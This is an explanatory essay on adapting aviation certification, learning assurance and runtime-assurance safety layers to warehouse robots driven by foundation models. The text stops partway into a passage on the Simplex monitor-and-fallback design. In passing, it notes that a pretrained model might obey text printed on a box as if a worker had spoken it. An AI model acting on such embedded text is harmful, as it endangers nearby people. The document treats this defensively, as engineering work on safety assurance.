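# Aviation-style certification and assurance cases for robots controlled by foundation models

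## How aircraft are certified and how foundation models control robots

Type certification is how a civil aviation authority approves the design of an aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs it in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) runs it in the European Union. The manufacturer identifies how the design could harm people, grades each possibility by severity, shows that the worst ones are extremely unlikely, and documents how its engineers developed and checked everything that affects safety. If the authority is satisfied with the evidence, it issues a type certificate, which covers the design rather than any individual aircraft.

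In recent years robot makers have begun to use foundation models to control their machines. A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data, much of it text and images from the web, and then adapt to many tasks. A robot with such a model can follow instructions that nobody programmed it to follow. Companies want this flexibility, but it also means that nobody has a written description of everything the robot will do. Aviation has an exceptional safety record with complicated and dangerous machines, which raises the question of whether its methods would work for these robots. Some people would extend those methods to the way developers train the model. Others would instead certify a simple safety layer around the model, argue for the safety of the whole system in an assurance case (a structured argument backed by evidence), or rely on the existing rules for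 industrial machinery.

### Agreeing on the rules and listing the failures

A certification project starts with the certification basis, the set of rules that the design has to meet. According to *Designation of applicable regulations* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, these are the airworthiness rules in force on the day the manufacturer applies. An application for a large passenger aeroplane is valid for five years unless the FAA has agreed to a longer period, so a slow project may have to meet newer rules. When the rules contain no adequate standard for a "novel or unusual design feature", the FAA writes special conditions, which according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) have to provide the same level of safety as the existing rules.

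The manufacturer then proposes its means of compliance, the plan for showing that the aircraft meets the rules. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, notes that suppliers cannot get a computer or program certified separately. The FAA certifies complete aircraft and engines, because many dangerous situations come from unexpected interactions between systems that seemed separate. In one incident he cites, false signals that the thrust reversers had unlatched made the slats retract during take-off. Slats are panels on the front of the wing that add lift at low speed.

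The central rule for the aircraft's systems is section 25.1309 of the US regulations, which has a close European counterpart. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way of complying with it. The basic unit is the failure condition, which is an effect on the aircraft, its occupants or other people that failures or errors cause or help to cause. Errors include mistakes in the requirements, the design or the code, so the definition covers these as well as broken parts.

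Engineers use a functional hazard assessment to identify failure conditions. They ask what would happen if each function of the aircraft and its systems were lost, worked incorrectly, or activated when it should not. Rushby notes that the last two are often worse than loss. Engineers start the assessment while the design can still change, and they do not need to know how the function will be built. The FAA's example is a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be very complicated, but it can fail in only a few ways that matter: false alerts, misleading information, or no prediction.

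As a small example, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, graded the failures of a system that controls cabin or emergency lights. It uses neural networks to recognise, from electrical measurements, which device someone has connected to a socket. If it recognises nothing, the cabin lights stay off, which has no safety effect because the emergency lights still work. The same failure in the emergency lights is hazardous. Mistaking another device for a lamp and powering it like one could start a fire, so they classed that failure as catastrophic. Reporting a dead lamp as healthy is major. The grade depends on what the function does in the aircraft, not on the technology it uses.

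The list's completeness depends on people. The FAA asks for experienced engineering judgement and early discussion with the authority. It also warns that several conditions that are each minor or major alone may together have a hazardous or catastrophic effect.

### How rare is rare enough

The worse the effect, the rarer the failure condition has to be. The table below gives the FAA's limits for large aeroplanes. Its last column gives the development assurance level, a grade for how much evidence the developers of a function have to produce about their work. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) describes how the levels correspond to the classes.

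| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed frequency in words | Allowed probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
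| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries; much more work for the crew | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Some discomfort; slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement | E |

Engineers calculate the probability as an average. They predict how many times the condition will occur over the lives of all aeroplanes of the type, and divide by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. "Extremely improbable" also means that nobody expects the condition to occur even once in the life of the entire fleet.

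Where does one in a billion come from? From Concorde, more or less. In the 1960s the British authority took severe accidents to happen about once in a million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such failures together. Adding up every hazard to check the total was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

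10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Rushby derives the same figure another way. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 catastrophic failure conditions each, and none of these is to happen in the life of the fleet, each condition can have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Modern fleets are far larger and fly more, as Rushby notes, so neither derivation holds for today's aircraft. The FAA keeps the number because aircraft designed with it, and with the rest of the method, have been acceptably safe in service. It does not treat the figures as accident targets, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

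Apart from narrow exceptions, a single failure must also not be catastrophic, however low its calculated probability.

Engineers show all this in a system safety assessment. In a fault tree, they start from a failure condition and work down to the combinations of faults that would produce it. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they start from each part and work up. They then multiply the probabilities of the faults in each combination. Suppose a catastrophe requires a backup to have failed unnoticed and the main system to fail after it. If the chance that the backup has already failed is 1 in 1,000, and the main system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the combined rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the backup fails once in 100,000 hours on average, the maintenance schedule has to include a check every 100 hours to keep the chance of an unnoticed failure within 1 in 1,000.

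Multiplying the probabilities of the two failures is valid only if the failures are independent. Assessors therefore spend much of their time looking for things that could cause both at once, such as a fire, a shared power supply or the same mistake in both designs. The calculation leaves out crew errors, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to assign them probabilities. The FAA asks instead whether the crew would notice the failure and have a reasonable chance of dealing with it in time.

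### Why software gets a level and not a failure rate

Parts such as pumps and relays wear out and break at rates that engineers can measure. Software does not wear out, so when it fails, the cause is a mistake that was there from the start, and it will fail again whenever the same circumstances recur. A second copy does not help, since it contains the same mistake. *Introduction to DO-178C* (2022), published by Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools, makes the same distinction. It says that engineers can calculate the probability of a system failure when components have known failure rates, whereas software failures come from design errors.

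Testing alone is not enough. Engineers can try everything that simple equipment does, but the FAA regards this as impossible or impractical for integrated systems, because nobody can determine all their states or run that many tests. Flying test hours until a one-in-a-billion failure occurs would also take far too long.

Aviation controls development through development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. Assurance levels determine how much of this work developers must do. For airborne software, the usual guidance is DO-178C, which the standards organisation RTCA issued in December 2011. Rapita Systems counts 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at Level B and 62 at Level C. The levels differ more in how many objectives require checking by someone independent of the developers: 33 at Level A, 21 at Level B and 8 at Level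 C.

Rapita also prints a failure rate beside each level, with 10⁻⁹ next to Level A. That rate applies to the failure condition on the aircraft. Level A describes how people wrote and checked the software, and does not establish that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

So why should more evidence that a program is correct make it suitable for jobs where failure has to be rarer? Rushby calls this a conundrum, and says that it has received scant attention. The answer Rushby favours is to ask how likely it is that the software is perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Let p be the probability that it is imperfect, and q the probability that an imperfect program fails on a given occasion when the system needs it. Then

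P(failure) ≤ p × q

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, so they set p, the probability of imperfection, to 1. They want extensive random testing, typically to show that q, the probability that imperfect software fails, is below 10⁻³. Aviation regulators in effect assume that q is 1, so safety depends on making p small, which is the purpose of the DO-178C objectives.

Rushby doubts that Level A brings p down to one in a billion. Judging by incidents in service, the failure rate of recent flight software may be around 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. Aircraft also undergo a great deal of testing for which the software developers claim no credit, and if that brings q below 10⁻³, Level A may deliver a p of only about 10⁻⁴. These rough estimates concern DO-178B, the previous version, but they suggest that the guidance alone cannot explain the safety record. Rushby attributes part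 of it to experienced companies, slow change from one generation of aircraft to the next, and scrupulous investigation of accidents, none of which a robot maker gains by adopting the guidance.

### One requirement, from hazard to test

Two documents from SAE International, an engineering standards body, cover the work that comes before anyone writes code. *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (ARP4761A, 2023) covers the hazard assessment and the fault trees, among other methods. Engineers use it to find out how bad each failure would be. *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (ARP4754B, 2023) covers defining what the aircraft and its systems should do, checking that the requirements are right, and checking that the design meets them. Engineers use it to turn the safety findings into requirements and development assurance levels. The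 software team then follows DO-178C, and the electronics team follows a companion document, DO-254. The FAA accepts both SAE methods but does not require them.

An invented example shows how a requirement is passed down this chain. Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wing that destroy its lift after touchdown, so that the aircraft's weight rests on the wheels and the brakes can grip. Suppose the hazard assessment finds that deploying them in flight would be catastrophic. The software that commands them is then Level A, and the system engineers give the software team a requirement that the spoilers deploy only when the aircraft is on the ground with the throttles at idle.

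From this the team writes a high-level software requirement: the software shall command deployment only if the left wheel sensor shows load, the right wheel sensor shows load, and the throttles are at idle. Low-level requirements follow, with enough detail to code from. One of them might specify that a wheel counts as loaded after three readings in a row above a set threshold, 20 milliseconds apart. Somewhere in the source code there is then a line such as

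deploy = left_loaded AND right_loaded AND throttles_idle

At every step the engineers record which item came from which. These records are called trace data in DO-178C. An auditor can follow them from the hazard down to this line, or back from the line to find out why it exists.

The testers write their tests from the requirements. The outline of DO-178C in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) distinguishes normal-range cases from robustness cases, which would include, say, a wheel sensor reading that is physically impossible. At Level A the tests also have to achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For the line above, four tests are enough:

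| Left wheel loaded | Right wheel loaded | Throttles at idle | Spoilers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |

Trying every combination would take eight tests. With 20 conditions joined in the same way, it would take more than a million, while MC/DC would need 21.

This procedure finds untested code as well as wrong answers. The tests come from the requirements, but the testers measure coverage on the code. If no test reaches a piece of code, either a test is missing or no requirement calls for that code, and someone has to explain why it is there. Rushby adds that the requirements have to be about as detailed as the code, since tests written from vaguer requirements would not reach every branch.

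It does not catch a wrong requirement. If the rule for deploying the spoilers is wrong, all four tests still pass. Rushby concludes from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all failures of flight software come from poor requirements and none from programming errors. Rushby also wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had come from a software error. That was before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. In both, software that was working as designed repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor.

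### The certificate and the years after

Designated Engineering Representatives, who work for the companies but are approved by the FAA, do much of the day-to-day checking. Rushby concedes that this looks bad, but sees a case for it because they may know the system better than an outsider would and there are more of them. They review the software at set points during its development.

When the FAA is satisfied, it issues a type certificate, which approves one particular design for use within stated limits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Type certificate*, the certificate includes the type design, the operating limitations, a data sheet, the regulations that the design meets, and any further conditions. A manufacturer that wants to change the design must at least assess how the change affects the existing safety assessment.

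Continuing airworthiness means keeping a certified aircraft safe in service. Operators carry out the maintenance that the safety assessment relies on. Some periodic checks, such as the 100-hour check of the backup, can become mandatory as certification maintenance requirements. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) has a section on reporting failures, malfunctions and defects to the FAA, which can order repairs across a fleet. SAE International has separate guidance for aircraft in service because ARP4761A covers only new designs and changes to existing ones.

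### How a foundation model controls a robot

As a hypothetical example, a company has a fleet of 1,000 wheeled, two-armed robots in its warehouses. They carry totes, the plastic boxes that hold goods, between shelves, carts and packing tables. They work among people, who tell them in ordinary speech what to move and where. Each robot works 2,000 hours a year, for a fleet total of 2 million robot-hours.

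The robot runs on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a foundation model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed VLA designs and found that nearly all the leading ones build on a vision-language model, a network that already handles images and text together.

The training of that network, called pretraining, does not have to involve a robot. Developers feed it enormous numbers of images and texts from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the network) until it is good at tasks such as matching pictures to descriptions and predicting the next piece of a text. As a result, the warehouse robot can pick out "the dented blue tote" even if nobody at the company labelled a picture of one. Many designs combine two image encoders, which convert pictures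 into numbers. One is trained on images with captions and is good at identifying objects, while the other is trained on images alone and is better at capturing shape and position, which matter more for gripping.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations comes next. People steer the robot through its tasks by remote control. At each moment the developers record the camera images, the positions of the joints, the instruction, and the movement that the operator made. Training then adjusts the parameters so that the network assigns a high probability to the operator's movement in that situation. In symbols, with o for the observation, ℓ for the instruction and a for the operator's action, a typical version of this training lowers the average of

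−log π(a | o, ℓ)

over all the recorded moments. Here π is the policy, the learned function that chooses the robot's next action from what it observes. The formula contains nothing about totes, shelves or people. If the operators slowed down whenever a person came near, the policy will probably slow down too, at least in situations like the ones in the recordings. Nobody has told it to.

A language model produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so its output needs some adaptation to control a robot. One solution is to divide the range of each movement into bins and add a token for each bin to the list. If the hand can move 5 centimetres either way in one step and there are 256 bins, each bin is about 0.4 millimetres wide. Xu and colleagues call RT-2, a Google model that worked this way, a milestone.

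Models usually generate action tokens one after another, which takes time, and bins make movement less smooth and precise. Many other models output continuous values and generate a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, all at once. They often start from random numbers and refine them over several passes into a smooth motion. Chunks add risk near people because the robot may finish one before using a new image. During a half-second chunk, a worker who starts walking at 1.5 metres per second can move 75 centimetres without the robot adjusting its motion.

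Large models are slow, and robot arms need new commands many times a second, so many systems use a large vision-language model as a planner and a smaller, faster controller to move the arm. The planner runs at a low rate and breaks an instruction such as "clear that table but leave the red tote" into steps such as "pick up the blue tote". The controller turns the current step and the latest images into joint movements. Xu and colleagues describe several of these hierarchical systems. In some of them, the planner chooses among distinct skills and the controller produces continuous motion.

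In the warehouse fleet, a failure condition at the aeroplane table's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would occur about once in 500 years. But aviation reserves that limit for accidents with at least two deaths. A failure that caused a robot to crush one worker to death would be classed as "hazardous", where the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour. For this fleet, that allows one death every five years from each such failure condition. A warehouse operator or labour inspector would probably not accept that. The classes suit a vehicle full of passengers, and anyone who applies them to robots will have to redefine them.

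Tracing requirements is a harder problem than redrawing a table. Aviation's process starts from written requirements and traces each one to code and tests. But the warehouse robot's policy was trained on images, text and demonstrations, and no line in it corresponds to "stop when a person comes near". Goodloe writes in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that "the data is the algorithm", and it is unclear what a specification would look like for something that engineers can define only by examples, such as a hummingbird.

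## The first view: certify the way the model is trained

A learned model's behaviour comes from its data and training, so checking its code line by line would miss most of what matters. EASA, the FAA and a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, want to keep development assurance and extend it to the data, training and trained model. EASA calls this learning assurance.

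Supporters of this view accept that some of the old checks no longer work. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers cannot link a requirement to particular weights (the network's parameters), because those numbers mean nothing to a human reader. Coverage measurement fails too, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage without revealing anything.

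The case for certifying the training process anyway is stronger than this suggests. Development assurance is a planned search for mistakes, and the mistakes in machine learning also have well-known sources that engineers can look for, such as missing data, wrong labels, training conditions that differ from the conditions of use, and test data that leaked into the training set. Engineers can also freeze the model after training so that the software stays the same from one flight to the next.

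There is also a precedent from Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, which built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose this function because the risk was low, since the pilot still chooses the altitude and the assurance level is D. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the company's own account, but the FAA approved the agreement.

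### From operating conditions to data

Engineers often draw development as a V. Requirements become more detailed down the left side, and tests go back up the right side from small parts to the whole system. Learning assurance adds another V in front, making a W. Developers define the data, train the model and verify it in the first V, then turn the trained model into software for the aircraft's computer and verify it again in the second. *CoDANN II* (2021), by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft, reproduces the W diagram from their 2020 report.

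EASA's concept paper Issue 02, published in March 2024, describes the steps most fully. Its definition of learning assurance closely follows that of development assurance. Developers have to show that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements. They also have to show that the component generalises to inputs it has not seen and is robust in adverse conditions.

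Suppose a company is developing a camera that finds the runway during an approach and shows the pilots where it is. The company starts with a learning assurance plan and the requirements for the camera, which come from the aircraft's hazard assessment, as usual. One requirement might be that the camera locates the near edge of the runway to within 10 metres in 99% of images taken from less than 3 kilometres away.

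The engineers then define the operational design domain (ODD), a list of parameters and ranges that declares the conditions in which the camera has to work. The parameters include distance, height of the sun, visibility, width of the runway and blur from vibration. Some ranges depend on others, and specialists review the list for errors and omissions. An auditor can then trace each parameter to the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog article about EASA's latest proposal, reports that the agency regards the ODD as a "proxy" for the traceability that learned systems lack. The company can show that it had declared and prepared for the situation, even though it cannot show which rule produced the output.

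Before collecting any data, the company specifies how accurate and detailed the data for each parameter must be, how people will label it, and how to trace its origin. It also specifies how well the data must represent real operations. The company then collects images, cleans and labels them, and divides them into three sets. The developers fit the model on the training set and compare versions of it on the validation set. They keep the test set for the end, and in safety-related work it may not share any data points with the other two.

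Checking that the data is complete is laborious. EASA suggests dividing the ODD into boxes and counting the examples in each. Five parameters with ten intervals each give 10⁵ = 100,000 boxes, and an empty one might be a narrow runway in haze at sunset. The company also checks whether the proportions in the data match real operations. Standard statistical tests can do this for quantities like altitude or brightness. They are too shallow for whole images, since nobody can list every possible background, and EASA expects a good deal of expert judgement. The company ends up with the data sets, the counts, a report on labelling errors, and records that let someone else repeat every operation on the data.

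### From data to a verified model

Before training, the developers write down the type of network, the quantity that training will minimise, the starting values of the parameters and the performance they expect. They also have to give a figure for how much worse the model could do in operation than in development. EASA's paper includes the classical formula for this generalisation gap:

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

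Here N is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexibly a type of model can fit arbitrary patterns. For a very small network with d = 10,000, a million training images and δ = 5%, the formula gives 0.23, so an error rate of 1% in training could be as high as 24% in operation. Reducing the gap to one percentage point would take about 1.2 billion images.

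EASA concedes that such limits are often far too loose for neural networks, and points to limits that depend on the test set instead. With about 15,000 independent test images, a standard limit of this kind lets the company say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured one, whatever the size of the network. This holds only if the test images are a fair sample of the images the camera will capture in use, which is why so much of the work goes into the ODD and the data.

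From the training itself the developers keep the learning curves and the results on the validation set, along with evidence that they could repeat the process and get a similar model. They then verify the trained model in several ways:

- They measure its performance on the test set and pass the result to the safety assessment.
- They test it against each requirement, as they would with ordinary software.
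- They examine how much the result changes if some of the training data or the random starting values change.
- They add noise to the inputs throughout the ODD, and try fog, snow, conditions outside the ODD and inputs that someone has designed to mislead it.

If the model fails and the developers improve it, they may need a new test set, because they have learned something from the old one.

Tests cannot cover every possible image. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone therefore cannot meet EASA's objectives, and that this has led researchers to mathematical proof. The program Reluplex proved ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Each network had a few hundred neurons and took in a handful of numbers, not camera images. EASA calls proof promising but says it seems to work so far only for small regions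 around particular inputs.

### From the trained model to the aircraft

The trained model has to run on a small computer in the aircraft, so developers remove the parts needed only for training, convert the model to another format, and sometimes store its numbers with less precision. They have to identify each change and show that it keeps the model's behaviour within agreed tolerances. The result is software, so the team develops it under DO-178C. Graphics processors, the chips that usually run neural networks, do not fit the existing hardware guidance, and EASA says they will need separate guidance.

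The team then reruns the test set on the real computer, repeats the tests with noise and bad weather, and explains any difference from the earlier results. Finally, it connects the camera and the rest of the system and tests the requirements once more. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that this last stage is unavoidable because nobody can confirm from the separate pieces of software and hardware that the installed model still matches the trained one.

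All this is respectable evidence for the runway camera, because every image has one correct answer, the conditions can be listed in a table, and the company chose the data for the purpose.

### Where the rules stand

EASA's concept papers tell companies what the agency expects. They are not law, but EASA can apply them to individual projects. In Issue 02, EASA says it will initially refuse machine learning in functions at Levels A and B, and will accept unsupervised learning, in which the training data has no labels, only at Level D. It also refuses models that continue to learn in operation.

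EASA sorts systems by how much authority they have, separately from how dangerous a failure would be:

| AI level | Who decides and acts |
|---|---|
| 0 | The system analyses information in the background, with no direct contact with a user |
| 1A | The system improves what a person perceives; the person decides and acts |
| 1B | The system suggests decisions or actions; the person decides and acts |
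| 2A and 2B | The system can choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees all of them and can override it at any time |
| 3A | The system decides and acts; a person monitors it remotely and can step in |
| 3B | The system decides and acts with no person involved |

At Level 2A the system helps a person reach that person's goal, while at 2B they work together on a shared one.

EASA took the first step towards binding rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). It responds to the EU's AI Act and covers AI Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning, knowledge-based, hybrid and generative systems for later. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and error, with rewards for good results.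 Robot developers use this method, sometimes after training on demonstrations.

A second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, would connect this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's paper for a September 2026 conference does not list it among the agency's recent AI publications. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, rejects "black box" systems for safety-critical uses and warns against giving AI even limited authority in them.

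On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. Its announcement (EASA, 2026) says the new issue adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit rules and facts), and explores Level 3. Comments closed on 12 August. The blog article on the proposal says that large language models are now in scope and that companies may use off-the-shelf ones, under strict limits on criticality and after careful evaluation of their performance. EASA still thinks nobody can certify artificial general intelligence at present. A robot maker would therefore have to present its product as a machine for specific jobs in a defined setting, however general the model inside it is.

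The FAA has no comparable set of objectives. Its 2024 roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, sets out seven principles, most of which amount to using the existing process wherever it works, starting with simple functions at low assurance levels, and learning from real projects. The FAA also wants initial approvals to cover only models that stay fixed after training, and responsibility to remain with the people who design them. When the rules do not address an applicant's problem, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an issue paper, as they did for the cruising altitude network.

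The joint committee dates from 2019. Its draft standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for software, and to save companies from going through two different processes. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first issue to supervised learning, to models that do not change in operation, and to Level C at most, so a company cannot use it if the hazard assessment results in Level A or B.

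Even with these limits, the document is late. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and at the time, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and a study of reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. The group next meets on 7 December.

The FAA is also concerned that the draft concentrates too much on how developers work and not enough on the model they deliver. It would rather have measurements of the finished model: how precise it is, how large its errors are likely to be, how confident anyone can be in those figures, and how sensitive its output is to small changes in the input. The disagreement matters for robots because a company that has bought a model can measure it without knowing how it was trained. But measurements alone would not be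 enough, because the FAA's list also includes data completeness, which means that the data developers use to build the model has to cover all valid inputs.

### The warehouse robot

The company with 1,000 warehouse robots could do much of this for its own part of the work. It records the demonstrations itself, so it can write data requirements for them, check who operated the robot and how well, and count examples by lighting, tote size, aisle width and number of people nearby. Fine-tuning on demonstrations is also supervised learning, because the operator's movement serves as the correct answer. The company can freeze the VLA, convert it, install it and repeat the tests on the robot's computer.

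NPA 2025-07 does not cover the fleet's AI level. A worker tells each robot what to do, but nobody supervises each of the 1,000 robots closely enough to override it at any moment, so the fleet is at Level 3. VLAs are also based on the same technology as large language models, and Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, give large language models as an example of hybrid AI. EASA left both hybrid and generative systems for later.

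The larger problem starts with pretraining. EASA asks developers to collect data that suits the ODD and meets the data requirements. The web images and texts used to pretrain the VLA met no requirement about totes or warehouses, because nobody collected them with such a robot in mind. The company would have difficulty picking out the relevant ones afterwards, since the robot may recognise a dented tote because the model has seen dented cars and cans. EASA allows data from outside the system's operating conditions if it improves performance, but only exceptionally and for one or a few parameters, whereas nearly all of a foundation model's data comes from outside those conditions.

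Often the company cannot examine the data, because it bought or downloaded the pretrained model from a supplier who does not disclose the training set. It then cannot trace the data to its origin, estimate the share of wrong captions or look for deliberate tampering. It also cannot show what would happen if some of the data changed, since this would mean repeating the pretraining, probably several times. The theoretical limit on the generalisation gap does not help either. For a network, d is usually at least about as large as the number of parameters, so with 3 billion parameters the formula would require some 370 trillion examples to bring the gap down to one percentage point.

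Speech is harder to specify than brightness or the slope of a floor, because the things a worker might say have no obvious range. EASA allows developers to define some parameters by meaning, and mentions that data should reflect users' different accents. The company could try listing combinations, but 20 actions, 500 objects and 200 places already give 2 million commands. That count leaves out phrases such as "no, the other one" and "put it where Ana had it yesterday", as well as anything a worker says to a colleague while the robot listens. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) notes that EASA wants evidence that the ODD contains no safety gaps, and that providing it becomes a significant hurdle as the number of dimensions grows. Even without speech, 20 physical parameters with ten intervals each would give 10²⁰ combinations.

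The company could restrict the robot to a fixed list of tasks and have it ask for clarification when an instruction does not clearly match one of them. That would make the ODD much easier to manage. It would also remove much of the reason for using a VLA, though probably not all, since the robot would still cope with unfamiliar objects and untidy shelves.

The last difficulty is the missing trace from requirements to weights. For the runway camera, testing makes up for much of this, because each test image has a correct answer and the requirement sets how close the model must come to it. A robot can pick up a tote in many acceptable ways, and the operator's movement is only one of them, so closeness to the operator is a poor measure of safety. If a worker's hand is inside the gripping area in one recorded moment out of 10,000, a policy that does the wrong thing in every such moment could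 still match the operators in 99.99% of the test set.

The robot's actions also affect what it sees next. If the runway camera makes an error in one image, the error has little effect on the next image. If the robot grips a tote slightly off centre, the tote may tilt, leaving the robot in a situation that the operators never got into and the test set does not contain. The test set is then no longer a fair sample of what the robot will encounter. To get a fair sample, the company would have to run the policy on real robots or in a simulator, and again after each retraining.

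Researchers are trying to recover some of the lost trace by looking inside the models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) separates the internal features of a landing system's vision model into content and style. If the model's predictions rest mostly on content, that is evidence that it does not depend on accidental features of the training images. A robot maker could similarly check whether slowing down depends on features that represent people or on features that represent the bright vests they wore during the demonstrations. But the method tests only necessary conditions for a sound model, so a model could pass and still be unsound.

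### Can the method stretch to a pretrained model?

One way to rescue the approach would be to assure only the fine-tuning. Developers have to document the starting values of a model's parameters, and a company might present the pretrained weights as merely those values. EASA's paper gives this some support, because it allows an applicant using outside data to count a later stage as the data's origin, provided the applicant explains how the data was managed up to that point.

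An authority would probably not accept this. Random starting values contain no behaviour, whereas pretrained weights contain nearly all of the robot's information about objects and language. Fine-tuning changes the behaviour that the demonstrations cover and may leave the rest unchanged. For instance, a model that learned to read from web data might respond to words printed on a box as if a worker had spoken them, even though no demonstration taught it to. Tests of the finished policy could catch this, but only if someone thought to test for it.

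Another way is to treat the pretrained model as a bought-in component. Aircraft makers routinely buy parts, and the passage on off-the-shelf models in Proposed Issue 03 suggests that EASA is prepared to consider this approach. Careful evaluation would then replace some of the evidence about training. The supplier could also show its records to the authority in confidence, but even complete records would show only what was in the data, not that anyone had chosen it to meet a requirement. The company would still have to rely on its own tests, which are hard to complete because people can phrase spoken instructions however they like and some situations are rare.

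The remaining option is to keep the model at a low assurance level, as Collins did. A failure that crushes one worker is classified as hazardous under the aeroplane table, which means Level B. That is above both the limit in the draft standard and what EASA will initially accept. According to the blog article, Proposed Issue 03 could allow the required level to be reduced by one for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The robot would then need only Level C, if the company could show such a benefit and an EASA board agreed.

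Otherwise the company has to make sure that an error by the VLA cannot seriously hurt anyone. A dropped tote or a late delivery might then be the worst result, and Level D could be enough. But something other than the VLA would have to keep the arms away from people, and the authority would have to accept that this protection justifies the lower level. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that nobody needs to verify an unrestricted foundation model in full before using it, provided that engineers put boundaries around it that they can check independently. Learning assurance would then make the robot more dependable at its job, but the evidence that it will not injure a worker would have to come from the boundaries.

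## The second view: certify a safety layer around the model

In the warehouse robots, the boundary around the VLA could be a small program that checks every command before it reaches the motors and replaces the dangerous ones. The company would certify that program, along with the sensors and brakes it relies on, and assume that the VLA might issue any command. Engineers call this runtime assurance.

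Certifying a safety layer avoids most of the problems of learning assurance. The safety program has no pretraining data to trace, and its behavior doesn't depend on what workers say. Engineers can again write "slow down when a person comes near" as a requirement, turn it into code and test it under DO-178C. The VLA itself could stay at Level D.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes runtime assurance as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, at least until engineers can prove properties of neural networks directly. An ASTM International standard, F3269-21, already recommends how to certify such systems. Auto GCAS, a working example, takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. It does so only after the moment when a human pilot would have pulled up, to interfere with the mission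 as little as possible. But the untrusted controller is the pilot, and Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, so it is a precedent for the architecture but not for putting a VLA inside it.

*A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* (Ando, 2026) argues that a single large model cannot meet a robot's limits on delay, energy and safety, so authority over safety should be held outside the model.

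### A controller that can take over

The runtime layer in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* uses the Simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s. Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to upgrade controllers while the system kept running. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts:

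- The high-performance controller does the job well but comes with no guarantee. In the warehouse robot, this is the VLA.
- The fallback controller is simple enough to verify. It may do no more than bring the robot to a halt.
- The monitor tracks the state of the robot and determines which controller drives the motors.

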